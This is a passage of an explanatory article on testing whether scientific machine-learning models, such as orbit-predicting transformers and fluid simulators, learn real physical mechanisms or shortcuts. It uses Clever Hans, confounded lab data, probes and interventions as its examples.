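# Checking whether scientific AI models reach correct answers for the right reasons

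## How a model can be right for the wrong reason

Researchers in physics, chemistry and biology train machine-learning models to predict things that once took a theory or an experiment to find out, such as where a planet will be next month, what shape a protein folds into, or whether a molecule will block an enzyme. Such a model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes the numbers until the outputs match known answers, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. The rule may follow nature's mechanism, meaning the variables and steps that produce the outcome, or some other regularity that gives the same answers on the data at hand. A model can be highly accurate in either case, so researchers have had to devise separate checks of what it relies on.

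The standard cautionary tale comes from animal psychology. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse called Hans that tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof and also seemed to read, tell the time and recognise musical notes. In 1904 a commission of thirteen people led by the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no trickery. Stumpf's assistant, Oskar Pfungst, then looked for another explanation. In *Clever Hans*, he describes asking the same kinds of question when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. With number cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody did. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right when each man knew only his own number, and 29 of 31 when they knew the total.

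The horse Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 6% of 35 when large blinders blocked his view. People who asked him a question bent forward a little to watch his hoof, then jerked their heads up very slightly when he reached the right number. Hans began tapping when they bent forward and stopped when they jerked their heads up. Pfungst then made these movements on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times.

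A less careful version of the blinder test would have suggested that Hans could answer without seeing the questioner. With the smaller blinders that von Osten preferred, Pfungst could not tell in 39 of 108 tests whether Hans had peeked, and Hans got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten counted such tests as ones in which Hans had not peeked, and a Berlin newspaper reported that Hans could answer with his eyes covered.

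### When a rule is a shortcut

Hans tapped until the questioner's head went up. This rule worked in the courtyard, but its success there didn't support the claim that the horse could calculate, because that claim covers sums to which nobody nearby knows the answer. A shortcut in a model is likewise a rule that predicts well on the available data but fails under conditions that the scientific claim is meant to cover. Whether a rule is a shortcut therefore depends on the claim. A rule that holds only for one brand of sensor may work well for the company that sells the sensor but be a shortcut for anyone making claims about the ocean.

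The usual definition in machine learning is a little looser. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. Its example is a neural network, a model built from layers of simple numerical units, trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures, and nothing in them showed which was intended: the network could use shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

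Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as "intended" depends on the observer, which is a problem for science because the observer may be wrong. The definition above does not require people to recognise the rule. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes the reverse of the Clever Hans case: a network that succeeds by using features that generalise well but for which no human has a concept yet. In one of Boge's examples, Baldi and colleagues trained a network to pick out simulated particle collisions involving a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson. Physicists normally sort such events by derived quantities, such as the reconstructed mass of a particle that has decayed. Adding those quantities to more basic measurements helped the network only modestly, and a network given only the derived quantities did worse than one given only the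 basic measurements. The basic measurements evidently contained useful information that the derived quantities left out.

A rule can differ from the textbook without being a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues recommend never crediting a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning adequately explains the result, a principle adapted from animal psychology. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the ability, but testing must still show whether the model relies on a shortcut. An unfamiliar rule passes the relevant test if it keeps working across the laboratories, materials and years that the claim covers.

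### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory has tested 10,000 compounds, half of them active against some target. One column of the data is a noisy measurement of the property that causes activity, and predictions from it are right 90% of the time. Another column contains a faint trace of which machine tested the compound. The staff used a newer machine for most of the compounds they expected to be active, and predictions from the trace are right 95% of the time. The machine is a confounder, meaning that it varies with both the recorded data and the answer, so a model can use it in place of the real cause. In a new laboratory that assigns compounds to machines at random, predictions from the trace are right 50% of the time.

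If the two columns make their errors independently, 1,000 compounds divide up like this:

| | Original laboratory | New laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and trace both point to the right answer | 855 | 450 |
| Only the trace does | 95 | 50 |
| Only the cause does | 45 | 450 |
| Neither does | 5 | 50 |
| **Right answers if the model follows the trace** | **950** | **500** |
| **Right answers if the model follows the cause** | **900** | **900** |

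Training rewards right answers on the original data. Where the two columns conflict in that data, siding with the trace gives the right answer in 95 cases and the wrong one in 45, so a model that makes the best possible use of both columns will side with the trace in every conflict. It will use the measured cause only to set its confidence, which will be about 99% when the columns agree and 68% when they conflict. In the new laboratory, it will be right in 90% of the cases where the columns agree and in 10% of those where they conflict.

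The usual safeguard is to set some data aside at random, say 2,000 of the 10,000 compounds, and test on those. Because the selection is random, the test set keeps the same link between instrument and activity. The trace-following model gets about 1,900 of the 2,000 right, and a model that followed the cause would get 1,800, so the test ranks the model using the shortcut higher. Adding a million more compounds from the same laboratory would make that ranking more certain. This also happens outside invented examples. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) describes models trained to imitate an expert driver or robot operator, in which a shortcut improves the score on held-out expert data but fails catastrophically when the model takes control.

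Real networks also learn shortcuts because of how they are trained. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the most common training objective for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and that the usual training procedure favours simple functions.

Once the new laboratory supplies more than a ninth of the pooled training data, the trace is right less than 90% of the time overall and training favours the cause, unless the model can tell the laboratories apart and keep a separate rule for each. Testing on the new laboratory's data alone would reveal that a model relies on the trace. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) lists comparing scores on original and shifted data as one way to detect shortcuts. A drop in score is only a reason to suspect a shortcut, because the new laboratory's measurements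 might also be noisier, which would lower the score of a model that uses the cause too.

### Three questions and the checks that bear on them

Asking whether a model learned the cause involves three questions: whether the information is present in the model, whether the model uses it, and whether that use is correct about nature. In the worked example, the measured cause is present, and the model uses it to set its confidence but never to choose an answer. The rule it uses to choose answers is wrong about nature. The third question differs in kind from the first two because it concerns nature as well as the model. Boge and Mosig, in *Put it to the Test*, quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who takes explaining a model to mean understanding how it works, "as opposed to an explanation of how the world works".

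One way to check a model without looking inside it is to compare it with a deprived baseline, a simple model that is not given the information the task should require. If the baseline scores as well as the full model, the benchmark does not show that the full model used that information. *Clever Materials* (Jablonka, 2026) reports such baselines for five tasks in materials chemistry. One model predicted from a material's chemical description who had published it, in which journal and in what year. A second model then predicted the material's properties using only those predictions. This deprived model was right 90.1% of the time when identifying the most heat-stable tenth of metal–organic frameworks, a family of porous crystals, compared with 92.3% for a model given the full chemical description. For the most efficient tenth of perovskite solar cells, the figures were 90.0% and 89.9%. For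 battery capacity, the deprived model did no better than always predicting the average.

The near-ties are weaker evidence than they look. If a tenth of the materials belong to the top group, a model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time, so accuracy alone doesn't show that either solar-cell model learned anything. Jablonka's naive comparison guessed at random in the same proportions as the training data, which would be right only about 82% of the time, and Jablonka reports that the effect depends on the choice of measure. Research groups also specialise, so a guess about the author carries some information about the chemistry. Even a solid tie would not show how the full model works. It would show that the benchmark cannot settle that question, which is worth knowing before anyone claims that a model has learned chemistry.

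In a perturbation test, the researcher changes an input in a way whose correct effect is known from science, then checks whether the prediction shows that effect. Pfungst's fourteen taps are an example, because posture should not have changed the answer to 3 plus 4, but it did. In the worked example, the researcher would change the instrument trace but not the compound. The model's answer should stay the same, but it flips. The test gives direct evidence of what information the model uses, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals. However, an altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, so a bad prediction could mean only that the input was unfamiliar.

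A related method removes information from the data and measures how much worse the model performs. Chang and colleagues, whose work Boge describes, reweighted simulated particle collisions until the distribution of one physical quantity was flat. When they flattened the mass of a hypothetical particle, their network did no better than guessing. When the simulated particle interacted unequally with other particles and their antiparticles, the network failed completely only after they also flattened a quantity related to the angles at which electrons and positrons flew off. The network's success evidently depended on those quantities, although flattening one quantity also slightly disturbs others.

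Attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a prediction. On images, researchers draw the scores as a heat map. Many methods compute the scores from the network's internal gradients, which requires access to the model; others cover up parts of the input and record how the output changes. Attribution can point to a suspicious input that nobody had thought to test, but the scores need careful reading. In the worked example, the trace contributes 2.9 and the measured cause 2.2 to the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. Splitting the credit in that proportion gives the cause 43%, even though the cause never decides an answer. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) also notes that heat maps can fail basic sanity checks or shift under small changes to the input.

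The remaining checks on the model require access to its internals. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a known quantity from a network's internal activity. *The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) compares probing to recording from single neurons in a living brain. A successful probe shows that the quantity can be read from the network's activity, but not that the network uses it.

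Sometimes the activity of a network's units is clear enough to interpret without a separate probe. Boge describes SciNet, a network that Iten and colleagues built to predict a pendulum's motion by first compressing the observed positions into three internal units. The activity of one unit tracked the damping constant in the physicist's equation, another tracked the spring constant, and the third stayed almost inactive. Finding a constant in these units is nearly enough to show that the network uses it, because everything the network learns from the past motion has to pass through them. A large network has no such bottleneck and may contain a lot of information that it never uses.

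Probes find only what the researcher thought to look for, but a sparse autoencoder can find quantities that nobody listed in advance. It is a second network that represents the first one's internal activity as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the method as a form of dictionary learning, in which the features are the dictionary's entries. The researcher inspects the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name, such as "binding site". That name is the researcher's guess, and finding a feature, like a probe's success, is evidence only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it to reach its answer.

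To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers switch it off, or copy internal activity from one run of the network into another, and observe whether the output changes. Biecek and colleagues liken this to lesion studies, in which neurologists infer what a brain region does from what a patient loses when it is damaged. In the worked example, erasing the measured cause inside the model would change its confidence but not its yes-or-no answers, so a researcher who recorded only the answers would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the cause.

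### Why the data may not single out a mechanism

Even a complete account of what a model uses would not settle how nature works. McCormick (2026) makes the general argument in a position paper, *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*. Scientists rarely observe the drivers of a process directly, so they rely on proxies, which are measurements related to those drivers in some way. Many combinations of a hidden mechanism and a way of measuring it can produce exactly the same proxies. A question about the mechanism is "identified" only if every combination consistent with the data and the stated assumptions gives the same answer.

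McCormick's historical case is miasma, the theory that bad air causes disease. Foul smells, stagnant water and crowding did predict outbreaks, and sanitary reforms inspired by the theory often improved health. But sewage and crowding also determined people's exposure to microbes, so the same observations fitted germ theory. Recording more outbreaks along with more smells could not show which theory was right. Distinguishing them took evidence that separated the effects of smells from those of microbes, such as laboratory cultures and comparisons between households with different water sources.

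If two mechanisms produce identical data but give different answers to a question, no procedure that sees only the data can answer it reliably, however sophisticated the procedure or large the dataset. The procedure must behave the same way whichever mechanism is real. If it gives one mechanism's answer with probability *p*, it can give the other's with probability at most 1 − *p*. At least one of these probabilities is no more than half, so the procedure is wrong at least half the time for at least one of the mechanisms.

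The form of a hidden variable can also be ambiguous. McCormick notes that a quantity and its logarithm can explain the same measurements equally well, given a compensating change in how the measurement works. But the two forms imply different things about whether effects are additive. Finding an internal unit that tracks a physical constant therefore does not by itself show which form of the constant is correct.

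McCormick also illustrates the argument with Gregor Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed round yellow peas with wrinkled green ones, then crossed their offspring with each other. Under his rule of inheritance, the next generation shows the four combinations of shape and colour in the ratio 9:3:3:1. In a rival account without inheritance, two weighted coin flips determine each pea's shape and colour, and each flip lands on the dominant trait three times in four. Three quarters times three quarters is nine sixteenths, and the rival account predicts the same ratio. Counting more of these peas therefore can't distinguish the two accounts, but crossing the hybrids back to wrinkled green plants can. Among 1,200 offspring of that cross, Mendel's rule predicts about 300 of each kind, while the coin flips still predict 675, 225, 225 and 75.

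McCormick then trained small neural networks on simulated peas, 60 of them on only the original kind of cross and 60 on several kinds, each labelled. Every network then predicted the offspring of a round yellow plant and a wrinkled green one. Among the most accurate networks in each group, the average disagreement was 0.095 in the first group and 0.029 in the second, where zero means identical predictions. This result is less convincing than the arithmetic, because the first group had trained on only one pairing of parents, so the question fell entirely outside their data, while the second group had trained on the cross they were asked to predict. Networks can also agree and be wrong, though disagreement among equally accurate ones is a useful warning.

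Several objections to McCormick's argument have force, and McCormick partly accepts most of them. Larger datasets help when they add new environments or new kinds of measurement, as many do. Scientists have long used simplicity to choose among rival theories, often successfully, but McCormick considers it an assumption that scientists should declare along with the alternatives it excludes. Useful work does not always require an identified mechanism, because partial evidence can rule out candidates and accurate predictions are valuable in themselves. The argument is not against complex models. McCormick cites AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, as a success that combined a complex network with a narrow question, built-in geometry, evolutionary data and blind tests on structures its makers had not seen.

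The argument does rule out inferring that a mechanism has been discovered from accuracy and a coherent story alone. McCormick thinks large language models, the systems behind chatbots, make that inference more tempting because they tend to turn a set of compatible explanations into one fluent account. McCormick says how often they do this is still an empirical question.

When existing data fit several mechanisms, the remaining check is a new experiment for which those mechanisms predict different results. This requires no access to the model. *Unsatz* (2026), a study of how to evaluate automated discovery, gives an example in which two populations of organisms share a vessel and each grows more slowly when the other is abundant. They may harm each other directly, or they may compete for a nutrient that nobody is measuring. Suddenly adding more organisms to one population would distinguish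 the two explanations, because direct harm should affect the other population immediately, while competition should affect it only as the nutrient runs down. But an experimenter would need to have both explanations in mind already to think of this test and know how soon afterwards to measure.

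## Planetary orbits: does an accurate predictor learn gravity?

Planetary orbits are an unusually clean test of whether a model has learned the underlying mechanism, because physicists know the law, a computer can generate unlimited data from it, and two different accounts of the data predict the same positions for every planet. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Anyone who fits the right ellipse and timing to a planet's past positions can predict its later positions without knowing what keeps it on its path. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipse by a force. A star of mass *m*₂ attracts a planet of mass *m*₁ with a force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *r* is the distance between them. The planet's next position follows from its current position, its velocity and that force.

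Newton's law and a fitted ellipse give different predictions when conditions change. If the Sun's mass suddenly doubled, Newton's law implies that Earth would move onto a smaller ellipse and, at its closest, pass the Sun at a third of its present distance. An ellipse fitted to Earth's earlier positions would not predict this change. Fitting ellipses is a good way to predict undisturbed orbits, but it is a shortcut if the claim is that a model has learned gravity.

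### Training on simulated solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran this test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They used a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which learns by predicting the next item in a sequence. The paper is more broadly about foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, partly in the hope that a network will learn something deeper about its subject by learning to predict.

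The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and turned each system into a sequence of 1,000 observed positions. The time steps were one week in half the systems and six months in the other half. The simulation left out the planets' pulls on one another, which are tiny compared with the star's, so every planet traced an ellipse. The researchers divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the average distance between Earth and the Sun), into 7,000 bins. They trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict which bins the next position would fall into.

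The model predicted very well. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in true positions (R² above 0.9999). One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved. At 100 steps, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Nothing in this training favoured learning forces over learning ellipses. Like McCormick's peas from a single kind of cross, the orbits fit both explanations, and more orbits would not have helped distinguish them. Vafa and colleagues therefore needed a test that went beyond predicting orbits.

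### The inductive bias probe

A few examples always fit many rules, so any learning system must favour some rules over others, a tendency called its inductive bias. A physicist given a few values of an unknown quantity along an orbit would first try rules based on the masses, positions and velocities, because these determine everything else in Newton's mechanics. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should generalise from a few examples in the same way.

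Unlike the probes described earlier, their inductive bias probe examines what the network learns next. The researchers start with the "state" that the proposed theory assigns to each input, here six numbers made up of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They create a small dataset *D* in which the answer depends only on the state, and fine-tune a copy of the network on it, meaning that they continue its training on the new task. They repeat this with many datasets. If *M*(*x*, *D*) is the prediction for input *x* after fine-tuning on *D*, then for two inputs *x* and *y* they define

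*I*(*x*, *y*) = −min E[ ℓ( *h*(*M*(*x*, *D*)), *M*(*y*, *D*) ) ]

E is the average over the datasets, ℓ measures error, and the minimum is taken over a chosen set of functions *h* that convert one prediction into the other. For orbits, *h* left the prediction unchanged and ℓ was the squared difference, so *I* was the negative of the average squared difference between the predictions for the two inputs. A value near zero meant that the fine-tuned copies made nearly the same predictions for both inputs.

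The researchers calculate the same quantity, *J*(*x*, *y*), for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. The network's inductive bias towards the theory is then

*B*(*s*, *t*) = E[ *I*(*x*, *y*), given that *s* ≤ *J*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *t* ]

The test takes all the pairs that the oracle treats as about equally similar and measures how similarly the network treats them. If the network generalises as the oracle does, plotting *B* against *J* gives a 45-degree line.

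Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which every answer was a linear function of the orbit's state. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

A follow-up experiment largely answers the objection that the test was unfair. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so a network that receives only positions can't work it out, whereas the oracle received the mass directly. In the follow-up, the researchers trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. Both bodies in such a pair move visibly around their common centre, so the masses can be worked out from their motion. The results were still poor, even though the researchers also fine-tuned the transformer on two labelled points from every test orbit.

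### Recovering a law from the predictions

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the transformer could predict the force on a planet. They fine-tuned the original transformer on the orbits of the Solar System's eight planets, supplying the true force at 1% of the points and scaling the forces so that the largest in each orbit had length one. This scaling removes the masses, so the force depends only on the direction of the Sun and the relative distance. The transformer predicted the forces poorly. A simple comparison model, which averaged the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar true states, predicted them well, so 1% of the labels was enough for a model that compared points by their true state.

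To see what rule the predictions followed, they fine-tuned the network on force magnitudes in about 10,000 systems and applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five random samples of predictions, which they call galaxies, and got five formulas:

| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
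| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(*m*₂))) |

Three of the five equations don't contain the distance. The same search on the oracle's predictions returned Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Their evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the network has not learned gravity. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network's predictions on one pool of test systems, and they differed only by chance. If the predictions followed no simple formula, the search would return a different accidental fit each time, and the table would look the same. In the follow-up with comparable masses, the search returned a force proportional to *m*₁/exp(*r*), which at least weakens with distance.

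The researchers also gave three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in five solar systems, with ten force magnitudes for each. They did not tell the models that these magnitudes were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining points were also poor, though newer models have since replaced all three.

### Lattices and Othello

Orbits are continuous, so it is hard to say when two states are the same. Vafa and colleagues therefore also tested sequences from systems with a fixed number of states. In the simplest system, an object moves left, moves right or stays put along a short row of positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares it to a frog that jumps between lily pads and calls out each move. For these systems, the inductive bias probe reduces to two scores. One measures how consistently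 the fine-tuned copies give the same answer to sequences that end in the same state. The other measures how well they separate sequences that end in different states. A perfect score is 1, and 0 means no better than an uninformative model.

With two positions, the networks scored highly both on treating the same state alike and on separating different states. With five, every network still predicted only legal moves, but the transformer's scores fell to 0.48 on the first measure and 0.68 on the second. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

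The board game Othello has far more states. After training on 20 million games, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. It scored 0.70 and 0.62, while the same transformer fine-tuned from random starting values scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict the game had not made the network more inclined to use the state of the board.

The researchers also found evidence that the networks may instead track which next moves are legal. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often had pieces in the wrong places but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. The transformer was also worse at separating two different boards when the same moves were legal on both (0.46, against 0.63 when the legal moves differed). To predict a legal move, a network only needs to group boards by their legal moves.

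Another result points the other way. When the networks were fine-tuned to judge which player had more pieces on the board, the transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from random values. Learning to predict moves had evidently taught the network something about the board that it could use in a new task, even though the two earlier scores did not reflect it.

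### Does fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

Fine-tuning changes the network that the researchers want to examine. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why the orbit model seemed not to have learned gravity. They repeated the experiment with a transformer of the same size, but also kept a frozen copy, which was not trained further, and trained a linear probe to read the force from that copy's internal activity. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units, so it has little capacity to work out the physics by itself.

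In 50 tests on systems outside the range of the training data, the frozen network's probe had an average correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had partly converted positions into forces. After the whole network was fine-tuned, the correlation between its predictions and the true force averaged 0.05 but varied widely between tests. Fine-tuning only the last layer gave 0.65.

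Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning had changed the network's deeper layers most. In the units that changed most, the best correlation with a planet's speed or distance had fallen by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass had not fallen. They call this erasure, which is a strong term for a drop of that size. They attribute the drop to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass and the forces covered a narrow range.

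That explanation also weakens their main comparison. They list 10,000 trajectories for training the probe, drawn from the same broad distribution as the original training data, but they copied the narrow fine-tuning set from Vafa and colleagues. The gap between 0.91 and 0.05 therefore reflects both freezing the network and using better data. Training the probe and the fine-tuned network on the same examples would separate the two effects.

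The frozen network's representation of Newton's law was also only partial. Its probe had a correlation of only about 0.4 on Venus, and for Uranus it followed the pattern of the force but got its size wrong by about 70%. When the researchers ran symbolic regression on the probe's output, the best formula contained the correct 1/*r*² term and an extra sine term. The simplest formula they report is 1/(1/*r* + 1.16), which makes the force grow with distance.

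Even a perfect probe would not have contradicted Vafa and colleagues, because the force could be present in the network but unused. Internò and colleagues measured whether a probe trained on thousands of labelled examples can read the force from the network. Vafa and colleagues measured whether the network relies on Newton's quantities when it learns a new task from very few examples. The controls that Internò and colleagues list also don't include an untrained transformer of the same size, whose random activity would contain many functions of a planet's position, some of which might resemble a force.

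They are right that fine-tuning can mislead, in either direction. They also studied a network that predicted simulated supernova explosions badly. A probe on the frozen network for the gas's internal energy failed, as it should have, with a correlation of about 0.2. Fine-tuning the whole network raised the correlation to 0.71, because the network learned the energy during the test.

Another experiment suggests that fine-tuning does reveal something about what the network learned earlier. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, gave differently trained orbit models the same amount of fine-tuning on forces, with 25 labelled points per orbit. They measured direction by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the forces line up and 0 when they are at right angles. A plain transformer like the one Vafa and colleagues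 used averaged 0.34. Another averaged 0.54 after training on positions relative to the star, with an added objective of predicting how its own internal activity would change as the planet moved. If fine-tuning erased what the networks had learned, their earlier training should have made little difference. However, the researchers trained only one network of each kind for this comparison, and 0.54 is still well below the score of 1 for forces that point directly at the star.

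### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the original transformer had not learned forces. They attribute this to its design, which lacked three assumptions about the physical world.

Dividing space into bins discards spatial smoothness, the assumption that nearby places are alike. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers that start out random, so neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues examined the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released and tried to read each bin's location from its list with a linear probe. They got an R² of 0.86, but a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate accurate distances, let alone forces. In smaller experiments with simple waves, the amount by which R² fell short of 1 grew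 with the number of bins *V* and shrank with the amount of data *D*, roughly as *V*^1.33/*D*^1.15. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep R² the same.

The bins may also have obscured gravity simply because they were wide, at about 0.014 AU each. After a week, the Sun's pull puts Earth about 0.014 AU from where a straight line through its last two weekly positions would lead, but for Jupiter the difference is only about 0.0005 AU, a small fraction of a bin. With weekly positions, a network would therefore have to combine many of them to detect the pull on most planets, as it would to fit a curve.

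Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had found that continuous coordinates worked less well, which turned out to be due to instability. When a network predicts many steps ahead, each prediction becomes an input for the next, and small errors soon sent the simulated planet into the sun or off to infinity. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for errors in its inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size.

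With these two changes, the network fitted ellipses. Producing a network that calculated forces required a third assumption, that the future depends only on the immediate past. The conference summary of *From Kepler to Newton* describes this as recent events mattering more than distant ones, but the experiments used a stricter version, in which the network received only the latest two positions instead of up to 100.

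To find out what each network was calculating, Liu and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer and reported the best result:

| | Latest 2 positions | Up to 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Long-range predictions | worse | better |

Intermediate windows gave intermediate results. The researchers call the short-window network Newtonian and the long-window one Keplerian.

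Probes alone would not show that either network used these quantities, but a further argument applies only to the short-window network. Over a small time step, a planet's next position is roughly twice its current position minus its previous one, plus its acceleration times the square of the step. The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. To predict well, a network that sees only the latest two positions must somehow supply the acceleration term, so the short-window network almost certainly calculates something close to the force.

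The short window worked partly because the problem was simpler than the original. Every planet orbited a star of the same mass and was observed at the same interval, so its acceleration depended only on its position. In the solar systems that Vafa and colleagues simulated, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving but not how strongly its star pulls it, so a network would need at least three positions to predict orbits in those systems.

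The long-window network, which fits ellipses, also predicted better, so choosing by accuracy would favor it over the force-based network. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this. Christou and colleagues found a similar mismatch between accuracy and physics. They added a component that let their transformer predict each body's motion from its distance to the others and their relative movement, and the average squared error in position fell from 0.20 to 0.06. But angular momentum, which stays constant along an undisturbed orbit, drifted more than before (0.61 against 0.45 on their scale).

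### A known law as the answer key

Neither Internò and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues altered the force represented inside a network to see whether the predicted planet changed course. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) combines this kind of intervention with a known law, but for radar rather than orbits. Under the Doppler law, a radar echo from a moving object shifts in frequency by 2*v*/λ, where *v* is the object's speed towards or away from the radar and λ is the wavelength. The paper's network is a small transformer that receives the positions of 53 markers on a moving person and predicts the frequencies a radar would record. Its training data did not include the speeds or the Doppler shifts as such.

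The first step is a perturbation test with many settings. Chen and colleagues altered the recorded movements so that the speed along the radar's line of sight was multiplied by a factor α, while the sideways motion stayed the same. According to the law, the average frequency should also be multiplied by α. They scored the network by

1 − Σ(*a* − *b*)² / Σ(*b* − mean of *b*)²

where *a* is the factor by which the network's output changed, *b* is the factor that the law requires, and the sums run over the values of α. Perfect agreement scores 1, and the network scored 0.988. They limited α to between −1.16 and 1.16, because a larger factor could have produced speeds that the radar can't resolve. Beyond that range, the network departed from the law, but this might have been due to the radar's limit, the unfamiliar speeds or both.

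They then looked for the parts of the network responsible. They ran it on the original movement while copying in activity from the altered run for only some of its 18 components. Copying nine of them recovered 91% of the score. When the researchers copied the other nine instead, the output barely responded to the change in speed. Copying the first nine from an unrelated moment in the recording eliminated the agreement, so the result depended on the information these components carried about the altered movement.

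A search with probes alone could easily have missed this. Seven of the nine components were attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in its input. The best R² for reading the line-of-sight speed from a single head was 0.21, compared with 0.76 from all seven together.

A physical law also implies that some changes should make no difference. Sideways motion produces almost no Doppler shift, and when Chen and colleagues removed the line-of-sight motion and varied only the sideways speed, the network's predicted frequency hardly changed. Measuring accuracy on recorded movements would not have tested this separately, because people who walk past a radar usually move sideways and along the line of sight at the same time.

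Chen and colleagues have applied the method to one simple law in one small network, and they had to choose the law in advance. They also reduced each predicted spectrum to its average frequency, so the nine components may not explain the spectrum's finer details. Applying the method to gravity would be harder. The law of gravity predicts that a planet at twice the distance from its star accelerates a quarter as much, but a researcher can't test this by moving only the planet's latest position outwards, because the sequence would no longer be a possible orbit. The researcher would have to recalculate the whole history for each change.

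## Fluid and weather simulators: searching for known physics inside

A learned simulator takes the current state of a fluid or the atmosphere, usually as values on a grid, and predicts the state a short time later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input gives a longer forecast. A conventional simulator calculates each step from equations of motion, whereas a learned one learns only from examples. Many weather models learn from about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

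A low forecast error is weak evidence that a model has learned the correct physics. If small eddies account for 1% of the variation in a fluid's velocity, a model that predicts the large currents perfectly and erases every small eddy still gets an R² of 0.99. Good average accuracy also doesn't show whether the model conserves mass, how it responds to small disturbances, or how well it predicts a storm stronger than any in its training data. A model may do well on one of these and badly on another, so each needs its own test.

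### Walrus and a simple shear flow

Polymathic AI trained Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, on simulations of nineteen kinds of physical system, including plasmas, sound waves and ordinary fluids. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) examined it on a deliberately easy case, a two-dimensional shear flow in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and vortices form where they meet. The flows came from a dataset Walrus had trained on. Walrus received six true past states before each one-step prediction, so its errors could not build up.

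They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle one of the network's 40 blocks, using 112 simulated flows. It represented 2,816 internal values as a combination of 22,528 features, with 32 active at a time. To find features worth looking at, they compared each one with enstrophy, a measure of how much the fluid is spinning:

ℰ = ∫ |ω|² dx

Here ω is the vorticity, or local spin, and the integral runs over the whole flow. For each time step of a reference simulation, they summed a feature's activity across the flow. They then calculated how closely the ranking of these totals matched the ranking of the enstrophy values. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85.

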